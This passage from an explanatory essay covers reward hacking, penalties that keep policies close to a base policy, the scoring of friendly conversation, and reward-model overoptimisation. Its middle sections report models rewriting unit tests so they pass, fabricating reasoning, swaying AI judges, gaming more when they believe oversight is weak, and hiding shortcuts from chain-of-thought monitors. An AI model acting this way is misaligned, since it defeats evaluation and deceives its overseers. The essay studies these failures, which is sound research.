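| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 |

The base policy's average true value is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.28 × 3 = 1.84, and its average proxy score is 1.92. The covariance of the two scores is 0.587 and their standard deviations are 0.868 and 0.857, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.587}{0.868 \times 0.857} \approx 0.79$$

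By most standards this is a good proxy. It gives the better of two different replies from the base policy the higher score 94% of the time. Someone who checked 50 replies from the base policy would have a 36% chance of never seeing reply 4. But a policy that maximises the proxy always writes reply 4, which is worth nothing.

The damage depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose the assistant writes several drafts from the base policy and sends the one with the highest proxy score:

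| Drafts | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 3.87 | 0.40 |

At first the search mostly replaces poor replies with better ones, so both scores rise. After about six drafts, the growing chance of including reply 4 outweighs this benefit, and from 25 drafts on, the result is worse than not searching. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary behaviour is an average over mostly common replies, but search picks the highest-scoring replies, however rare. That accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a strong search will find.

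The definitions agree about this example, but not about every proxy. If reply 4 were worth 2.5 instead of 0, maximising the proxy would give 2.5, which is above the base average of 1.89. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, but the pair is still hackable in Skalse's sense, because the proxy ranks reply 4 above reply 3. Skalse's definition also covers a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by −1, which Laidlaw and colleagues exclude because nobody would choose it.

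A proxy can also be unhackable under Skalse's definition but hackable under Laidlaw's. Suppose users rate chats about holidays 5 and chats about tax 2, whatever the assistant writes, and the base policy's replies are in fact better in chats about holidays. The ratings correlate with the true value, but every policy gets the same average rating, so the proxy is trivial and therefore unhackable under Skalse's definition. A policy of writing rude replies scores as well as any other on this proxy but has a lower true value than the base policy, so the proxy is hackable under Laidlaw's definition.

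Laidlaw's definition seems more useful to someone deciding whether to optimise a proxy, because under it the result is hacking only if it is worse than the base policy they already have. But if that policy is poor, an agent can fall far short of what the designers want without its behaviour counting as hacking.

### Staying close to the base policy

If a proxy is reliable only for ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true return a policy gains over the base policy $\pi_0$:

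$$\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_0)}{\sigma_1} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi_0)}{\sigma_2}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a single reply, it is the sum of $\pi(i)^2/\pi_0(i)$ over all possible replies, minus 1, so it becomes large when the agent often does something the base policy rarely did. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

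For the four replies, the bound gives:

| Policy | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Always reply 3 | 2.57 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| Always reply 4 | 49 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Highest guarantee | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The policy with the highest guarantee writes reply 2 about 8% of the time, reply 3 81% and reply 4 11%. It is much better than the base policy and than maximising the proxy. However, it writes the worthless reply more than five times as often as the base policy does, and it falls short of the 3 it would achieve by always writing reply 3. The penalty for a rare reply is the same whether the reply is bad or brilliant. The theorem also covers only policies whose every action is one the base policy sometimes takes, so it gives no guarantee for a completely new way of handling a conversation.

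Developers of chat assistants usually penalize KL divergence instead. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a reply is under the new policy than under the old one, averaged over the new policy's replies. It penalizes very unusual behaviour less severely than $\chi^2$ does. In the four-reply example, the average true value reaches only about 2.24, even with the best-chosen KL penalty.

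For longer tasks, what the penalty compares also matters. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in visit counts, which include the situations the agent reaches, instead of changes in its actions alone. The two penalties are the same for a chat assistant that writes a single reply, but they can differ over many turns, because small changes in style can lead to very different conversations.

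They tested this by training each agent five times. The results below are median true returns, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

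The penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. In traffic and blood glucose, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, probably because good pandemic policies were very different from the base policy. The best of the six penalties the researchers tried there reached 21%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, and a designer who can't measure the true return couldn't select it that way.

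They also trained a language model, which scored 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. The base policy scored 16.37. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs. The "true" reward here was a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could hack that too with enough optimisation.

Other methods try to improve the proxy itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a single proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address cases with no good base policy to stay close to. They train an agent on the proxy, ask which of its attempts are better or worse than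 those of a mediocre reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers scores that were too high.

In the four-reply example, a few comparisons showing that reply 4 is worse than the others would be enough to bring its score below 3, and the agent would then choose reply 3. On a set of reward-hacking tests, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences in these experiments came from a formula applied to the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works when people fail to recognise a bad outcome.

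### The present range of cases

Reward hacking in language models now ranges from padded answers to tampering with the test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, sort the cases into four levels:

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to score well | Padding a reply to make it longer |
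| Representation | Shortcuts that the score can't distinguish from real work | A correct answer with invented reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | Text designed to sway an AI judge |
| Environment | The tests, logs or sensors behind the score | Rewriting a unit test so that it always passes |

Flattery is mostly a feature-level hack, and exploiting gaps in a rubric is an evaluator-level one. Verifiable rewards don't prevent hacking, because a check on the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it. One way to detect invented reasoning is to erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't contribute to it.

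Wang and colleagues explain all four levels by compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. This explains invented reasoning well, but compression leads to hacking only when the score leaves out something that matters. The result of a chess game compresses hundreds of decisions into a win, a draw or a loss, and little goes wrong, because the result is what the designers care about.

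Some current models also adapt their shortcuts to what they believe about the grader. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. This fits the earlier finding that late training snapshots of o3 behaved differently depending on what they believed the grader rewarded.

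### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of hacking, such as a plan to make the tests pass without fixing the program. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less so. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that KL penalties, the usual way of keeping a model close to its base policy, caused unfaithful reasoning.

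*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. As a result, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is the drop in how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought hacking had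 fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning).

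Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under that policy, developers who find a shortcut described in the reasoning have to fix the task or the score that rewarded it, which takes more work than penalising the model for describing it.

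## Why a friendly conversation is hard to score

In most of these experiments, researchers could tell that a proxy had failed because they had also written down the true reward. Nobody has done that for friendly conversation. Suppose a user tells a chat assistant about a failed job interview. The user froze on two questions, and the employer has already said no. The assistant could reply in three ways:

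- Flattering: the employer made a mistake, the user was obviously the best candidate, and the next interview will go well.
- Curious: the assistant is sorry to hear it, asks what happened, and keeps asking.
- Practical: the assistant is sorry to hear it, and offers to practise answers to the two questions.

Here are some invented scores for the conversations that follow, all out of 10 except the number of messages:

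| Reply | Messages | Mood at the end | Truthfulness | Usefulness a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Curious | 14 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Practical | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The curious reply scores highest on length, the flattering one on mood, and the practical one on usefulness. The curious reply also scores highest on truthfulness, but mainly because questions assert little that could be false.

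Which reply scores highest depends on how the last three columns are weighted. With equal weights, the practical reply gets 22 points, the curious one 21 and the flattering one 12. If mood counts three times as much as each of the others, the curious reply beats the practical one by 33 to 32. If it counts six times as much, the flattering reply beats the curious one by 52 to 51. The same message could come from a user with another interview on Thursday or from one who just wants to complain, and those two users would probably want different weights.

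### The case against any meaningful reward

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, drew a much stronger conclusion. For social dialogue, they wrote, "it is impossible to define a meaningful reward". They compared conversation with Go, where a computer can play millions of games and score every one of them. Conversation has "no winning", or at least none that a machine could score "generally, and repeatedly, and consistently, and automatically". Their reasons, which come from several parts of the paper, amount to four premises:

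- A conversation has no end state that everyone would count as success.
- At any point, a speaker could say a practically unlimited number of suitable things.
- The quality of a reply depends on the speakers' intentions, which no recording shows and which change as they talk.
- The context that affects the meaning of a reply has no limit, so no set of examples can cover it.

They also ruled out learning a reward from observed conversations, on the grounds that too few patterns recur often enough.

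A friendly conversation has no agreed end state. A chat about a failed interview may stop because the user has to make dinner, which is neither a win nor a loss. But reinforcement learning doesn't require a win. A thermostat can learn from a reward for keeping the room at the right temperature. Landgrebe and Smith also thought that a machine must be able to score every move, but a game-playing agent can learn from one number at the end of the game. Conversation has no scoring rule that everybody accepts. A designer can still pick one, such as asking users the next day whether the chat helped, and other people can then criticise it.

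The variety of suitable replies is a particular problem for scores that compare a reply with a reference reply. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a film. "Nah, let's do something active" is a good answer, and so is an enthusiastic yes. The two have no words in common, so BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with the reference, would score either one very low if the other were the reference. In translation, where the range of reasonable answers is narrow, BLEU scores for five systems had a 0.99 correlation with human ratings. For four sources of chat replies, the correlation was −0.54, though four sources are too few for a reliable figure.

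Comparing a reply to a single reference answer is a bad way to score conversation, because many different replies can be good. Having several good answers is only a problem when there is no independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Many theorems have several different proofs, for example, but a proof checker accepts them all.

### Intentions that nobody can see

Hidden intentions are a more serious obstacle. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation in which Mary's seventh remark refers back to her third. It reminds Jack of something in his past that Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind, so his answer seems erratic to her even though it makes sense to him. Even a pause is ambiguous, since it may mean that the conversation is over, that the other person is annoyed, or just that they are looking at their phone.

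We can estimate how much is lost by not knowing what a user wants. Suppose half the users who send the message about the interview want comfort and half want advice. Comfort is worth 8 to those who want it and 2 to the others, while advice is worth 9 to those who want it and 3 to the others.

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always comfort | 5 |
| Always advise | 6 |
| Ask first, if asking costs 1 | 7.5 |
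| Know what each user wants | 8.5 |

Because users' intentions are hidden, a score based on these averages is wrong about many individual users, but it still ranks the policies sensibly. It also favours asking, which seems right.

Scoring is harder when the user's intentions change during the conversation. A user who arrives wanting sympathy may leave wanting advice, partly because of what the assistant said. If the score uses the original wish, it penalises an assistant that helped the user see the problem differently. If it uses the final wish, an assistant can earn a high score by talking users into wanting whatever it is good at providing. The designer has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, and better measurement doesn't remove the need for that decision.

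The premise about unlimited context combines two claims. The first is that dialogue lacks the Markov property, because a remark may depend on something said long before the previous remark. This matters little today, since a language model receives the whole conversation as input and a judge can read it too. The second claim is that no data set could cover all human dialogue, because it varies as much as human culture does.

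Rare errors do more damage in scores than in replies. A model that responds oddly in one situation out of 10,000 is still pleasant to talk to. But if a reward is far too high in one situation out of 10,000, training may steer the model towards that situation.

### A complete score and a useful one

If the premises about intentions and context are broadly right, it's very unlikely that anyone will find a score that ranks every possible conversation correctly. The premises don't rule out a score that is right often enough to be useful for some purpose.

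Suppose assistant A is better than assistant B in 60% of conversations, and a judge picks the better conversation 70% of the time. The judge will then prefer A in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Distinguishing A's lead from chance would take about 100 comparisons with a perfect judge and about 600 with this one. The extra comparisons are inconvenient, but a company can afford them.

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge wrongly picks B because B is more flattering, extra comparisons will only make the wrong answer look more certain. A score with a known and narrow meaning may therefore be more useful than a vague overall one. For example, a check for false statements would catch the flattering reply to the job applicant, although it wouldn't show which of the other two replies is better.

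### What fluent models do to the wider conclusion

Landgrebe and Smith made the claim about rewards as part of a larger argument. They argued that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, so no program can reproduce it, and that no machine will have general intelligence because general intelligence requires dialogue. In 2019 they could point to chatbots that gave bland answers and lost track of the conversation, and to GPT-2, which had correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test. They thought machines would struggle even to work out what "them" refers to in "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died."

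Current models handle sentences like that easily, and hold long, coherent conversations on almost any subject. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could ever collect enough data to train such a machine. But Landgrebe and Smith set a stricter test than fluent text. The conversation had to be spoken, the machine had to see the other person, and that person should never need the kind of effort people make when dealing with a machine. They could still say that no system has fully passed this test. However, they also expected most people to notice quickly that a machine has no intentions, and fluent models make that expectation much less plausible.

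Fluency is weaker evidence against the claim about rewards, because language models acquired most of it by predicting human text, before any reinforcement learning. Predicting text doesn't require anyone to say what makes a conversation good. So the sceptics' conclusion that machines can't converse could be wrong even if nobody has a fully meaningful reward for conversation, as they claim.

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated their position without repeating the claim about rewards. Their argument now depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about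 5% a round. After 20 rounds, average wealth is 2.65 times the starting amount, but a typical player has 0.35 times the starting amount.

They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a model meets in use will never follow the same distribution as its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. This is a reasonable warning, but a model can still succeed without a guarantee. They also predict that tests made of truly new material will expose the models' weaknesses. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks later, cannot have been in any training data. We can learn less from it about conversation, though, because a computer can check a proof.

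The gamble suggests one way averages can mislead. If users' trust in an assistant rises and falls by percentages, average trust could grow while most users lose theirs. A designer who anticipates this can score the logarithm of each change instead. The two outcomes then score +0.41 and −0.51, which average −0.05, so the gamble correctly counts as a loss. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the example is too simple to carry over to real complex systems, and they are probably right about the whole of a person's life.

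### What earlier scores rewarded by mistake

Researchers had been trying to score conversations long before this dispute. In 1997 Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed PARADISE, a method for programs that carry out a task such as finding a restaurant. It used linear regression to predict users' satisfaction from how well the program completed the task and from various costs, such as the number of turns:

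$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success, each $c_i$ is a cost, and $N$ puts them on a common scale. The regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best fit users' ratings. Lowe and colleagues say this may be the first learned score for dialogue, but point out that it requires a task whose completion somebody can measure. Applied to a friendly chat with the same costs, it would give shorter conversations higher scores, even when the user wanted to keep talking.

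Microsoft released XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. Its developers scored it by conversation turns per session and counted more turns as better, whereas PARADISE counted them as worse. Each choice was reasonable for its purpose, but Landgrebe and Smith doubted that a program built to maximise turns per session would impress anyone. Six messages spent clearing up a misunderstanding raise the score as much as six spent on a good story. The score also doesn't show whether a user enjoys the company or has nobody else to talk to.

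In 2016 Jiwei Li and colleagues tried writing down some qualities of a good reply. Chatbots at the time tended to answer everything with "I don't know". The researchers had two programs talk to each other and rewarded replies that were not dull, did not repeat the program's previous turn, and were consistent with what had just come before. They detected dullness with a fixed list of phrases, so a dull reply that wasn't on the list could escape the penalty. The rule against repetition could also miss cycles longer than one turn, like the one in a simulated dialogue in *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li's Stanford thesis. Landgrebe and Smith called the results "appalling" and objected to training on synthetic conversations at all.

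The thesis also describes a way to avoid listing qualities by hand. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human replies from machine ones, and the chatbot earns reward for replies that the discriminator classifies as human. This is an automated version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. But human replies aren't necessarily good ones. Many people would answer the news about the interview with a cliché or a story about themselves. At best, a chatbot trained this way reproduces the usual mixture of human replies, and the discriminator might identify an unusually patient chatbot as a machine. If the discriminator is weak, fooling it is also little evidence that the replies seem human.

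Lowe and colleagues trained a network called ADEM to predict human ratings of a reply, given the conversation, the reply and a human reference reply. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some by chatbots and some by people, and had crowdworkers rate how appropriate each one was from 1 to 5. On new conversations, ADEM's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.12 for the better of two versions of BLEU. They still accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers left one source of replies out of the training data and tested ADEM on that source, the average correlation was only 0.13. It is risky to train a chatbot on a score with this weakness, because the training produces replies unlike those used to fit the score.

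ADEM also learned the raters' habits. The raters were asked how appropriate each reply was, and they tended to give high ratings to short, generic replies, which are appropriate in almost any conversation. Lowe and colleagues adjusted the training data so that ADEM couldn't score replies by length alone, but they still expected it to favour generic ones. They acknowledged that appropriateness is probably not all that people want from a chatbot.

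### Scoring the turns and the outcome

Recent systems avoid some of these mistakes by giving the agent a definite social goal. Many of them use SOTOPIA, a test environment from 2023 in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, a history and secrets. When it appeared, people did significantly better than GPT-4, the best model tested, on the hardest scenarios.

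Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, used a reward that combines the outcome with the quality of each turn. A language model scores every turn on six qualities: progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, sensitivity to the other person, consistency with the character, coherence with the conversation, and general quality as a turn. For each quality, it writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that suit the moment, and the score is the share that the turn passes. The weights depend on the stage of the conversation, with more emphasis on rapport early on and on the goal in the middle. The reward for turn $t$ is

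$$R_t = 0.3 \times (\text{weighted average of the six scores})$$

and the last turn also earns 1 × the score for the final outcome.

The researchers trained four small models and tested them with four different language models as partners. The results below are average rates of success on one set of SOTOPIA scenarios:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 52.3% |
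| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 69.0% | n/a |

Across four benchmarks, the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from scoring single turns. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 52.5% of the time before training, 53.2% after training on outcomes alone and 63.3% with the full reward. When the reward left out sensitivity to the other person, success fell only to 61.8%, but the partner's goodwill, which otherwise rose during training, ended up lower than before training. Without that part of the reward, the agent apparently learns to succeed in ways that harm the relationship.

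The per-turn score has a weight of only 0.3, but the agent earns it on every turn, so it adds up. Suppose each turn scores 0.7 and the discount factor is 0.95, the value the researchers used. An agent that reaches its goal and stops after 6 turns has a return of 1.89, while one that takes 12 turns has a return of 2.50. The longer conversation has the higher return as long as its six extra turns score above about 0.18 on average. One of the criteria penalises stalling, but failing that criterion alone wouldn't bring a turn's score down that far. The formula therefore has a milder version of XiaoIce's bias towards long chats, although this doesn't prove that the trained agents stall.

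*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. Before each reply, the agent writes a strategy, such as acknowledging a friend's hurt feelings and then suggesting a plan to meet. One reward measures how far the reply moves the agent towards its goal, and another measures how closely the reply follows the strategy. To choose between them, the researchers sample several replies and have a language model rate the progress each one makes. They use the goal reward if the ratings differ enough, and the strategy reward otherwise.

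They needed this rule because the ratings were noisy. In one experiment, they made eight versions of each of 50 dialogues, differing only by something like a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. Ratings of what was essentially the same dialogue had a variance of up to 0.6, a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

| System | Goal score, all scenarios | Goal score, hard scenarios |
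|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after imitating GPT-4o | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| The same with both rewards | 8.78 | 7.65 |

The final system scored 7.2% higher than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. About three-quarters of its improvement over the original Qwen model came from imitating GPT-4o's most successful conversations, before any reinforcement learning.

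These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can be applied to dialogue. Agents trained on a defined reward got better at persuading, negotiating and keeping the peace in simulated scenes. The evidence is weaker for friendly conversation, because every character in SOTOPIA is given a written goal, and the person who failed the interview may not have one.

### Success with models and success with people

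The second of these studies used GPT-4o to write the conversations that the small model imitated, to play the partner in the main tests, and to give the final scores. The researchers used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the training rewards, to make it harder for the agent to exploit its judge. But an agent that has learned GPT-4o's standards for a successful conversation may still do better with GPT-4o than with a person. In 50 hard situations, three linguistics students preferred the full method's strategies and replies to those of differently trained versions of the system, but they didn't talk to the system themselves.

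An agent's success rate depends heavily on its partner. After SocialRL training, the same Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded 43.3% of the time with another Qwen2.5-7B as its partner and 63.3% with GPT-5.5. That 20-point difference is about twice the agent's gain from training. The original SOTOPIA experiments had already found that weak agents make their partners perform worse. A success rate therefore applies to a pair of speakers, and it may differ if one of them is human.

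Real people may be less cooperative than simulated ones, a possible difference that is the subject of *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026). People also remember earlier conversations. In *Lifelong SOTOPIA* (2025), characters met repeatedly, and the goal scores of language agents with a simple memory declined over time, while people continued to do well.

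Wang and colleagues checked SocialRL's automatic judges against three human annotators, who rated 100 conversations. The correlation was 0.82 for the scores of single turns, 0.93 for success and 0.95 for the change in the relationship. These correlations are much higher than ADEM's and are good evidence that the judges rate a transcript much as people do, but they don't show that the score measures the right thing.

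One of their examples illustrates the difference. A character called Ethan wants his friend Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game, without offending him. Before training, the model playing Ethan was friendly and told Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin then suggested a one-minute limit himself. The judge scored this 0 because the solution hadn't come from Ethan. After training, Ethan proposed a timer, they agreed on 90 seconds, and the judge scored it 1. The relationship improved by the same amount in both conversations. Both would also have led to a faster game, and other players might have preferred the one in which Benjamin suggested the limit himself.

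The instructions for judging success also require an explicit quotation in which the other person agrees. That works for a timer, but if the goal were to comfort someone after a failed interview, the quotation would be something like "thanks, I feel better", which people often say to be polite. A human annotator reading the transcript would have the same difficulty. A human user could say a month later whether the conversation had helped, but this check isn't possible when a language model plays the user.

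## Scores learned from human comparisons

Shown two replies to the user who failed the interview, most people could say which they prefer, even though nobody has a rule that picks the best reply. Developers collect many such judgements and turn them into scores, which they use to train chat assistants and to rank finished ones.

### Why people compare replies instead of marking them

Suppose Ana rarely gives a reply less than 7 out of 10, and Ben rarely gives one more than 6. If Ana gives a poor reply 7 and Ben gives a good one 6, the poor reply scores higher. If each of them instead sees both replies and picks the better one, Ana's generosity and Ben's strictness no longer matter. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, add that the quality of open-ended text is subjective and hard to capture in one absolute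 mark.

Comparisons also lose information. A vote doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better, or whether both replies were bad. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that companies generally give paid raters detailed instructions about which styles and values to prioritise, so the judgements aren't purely the raters' own.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns votes into scores by assuming that odds multiply. If people prefer reply A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Choose any reply as a reference, and let $r_A$ be the logarithm of A's odds against it. The logarithm of A's odds against B is then $r_A - r_B$, which gives

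$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. A high score therefore means that a reply is better than the others, though it may still be bad.

In a reward model, a network computes $r$ from the prompt and the reply. Developers fit it by minimising the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

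$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the network scores the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Fitting the network therefore raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, most strongly where it gave the rater's choice a low probability. Afterwards, the network can score replies that no rater has seen.

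A leaderboard uses the same formula with one score per model instead of one per reply. The best-known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. On its scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so a model with a 100-point lead can expect

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}} = 0.64$$

or 64% of the votes, with a tie counting as half a vote for each model.

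| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

### What happens when training optimises the reward model

Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually agree with at most 60–75% of human choices they were not trained on. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, which no model could predict. The rest is the reward model's own error, which an agent trained on its scores may learn to exploit.

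Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model could be optimised against such a score before the score became unreliable. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, which means writing $n$ replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

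They measured the distance from the original language model as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps going up. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which takes about 147 drafts, and disappears at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million.

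Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score the language model reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model $k$ times during training would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain from reinforcement learning, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same.

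The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is not a person. People sometimes choose a reply that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of error. Real training could therefore go wrong sooner than the curves suggest.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still describes training against reward models as helping at first and over-optimising later. It lists remedies including more detailed feedback, limits on the optimisation, and ensembles, which combine several reward models so that one model's error counts for less. Rafael Rafailov's group found that performance also rises and then falls in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

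Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled a gap in the 2022 results, which had no clean formula for the amount of data. They derived one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ replies, so the most they can do is identify the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 replies is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

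They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results are strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but not of the curve's exact shape. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

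Developers can also use the formula to decide how hard to optimise. The KL they allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human raters or reinforcement learning, since they only selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model.

### Objective mismatch

Developers of a chat assistant track at least three numbers: how often the reward model agrees with raters, how much reward the assistant earns, and how well it does in evaluations. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others, a problem Lambert and Calandra call objective mismatch.

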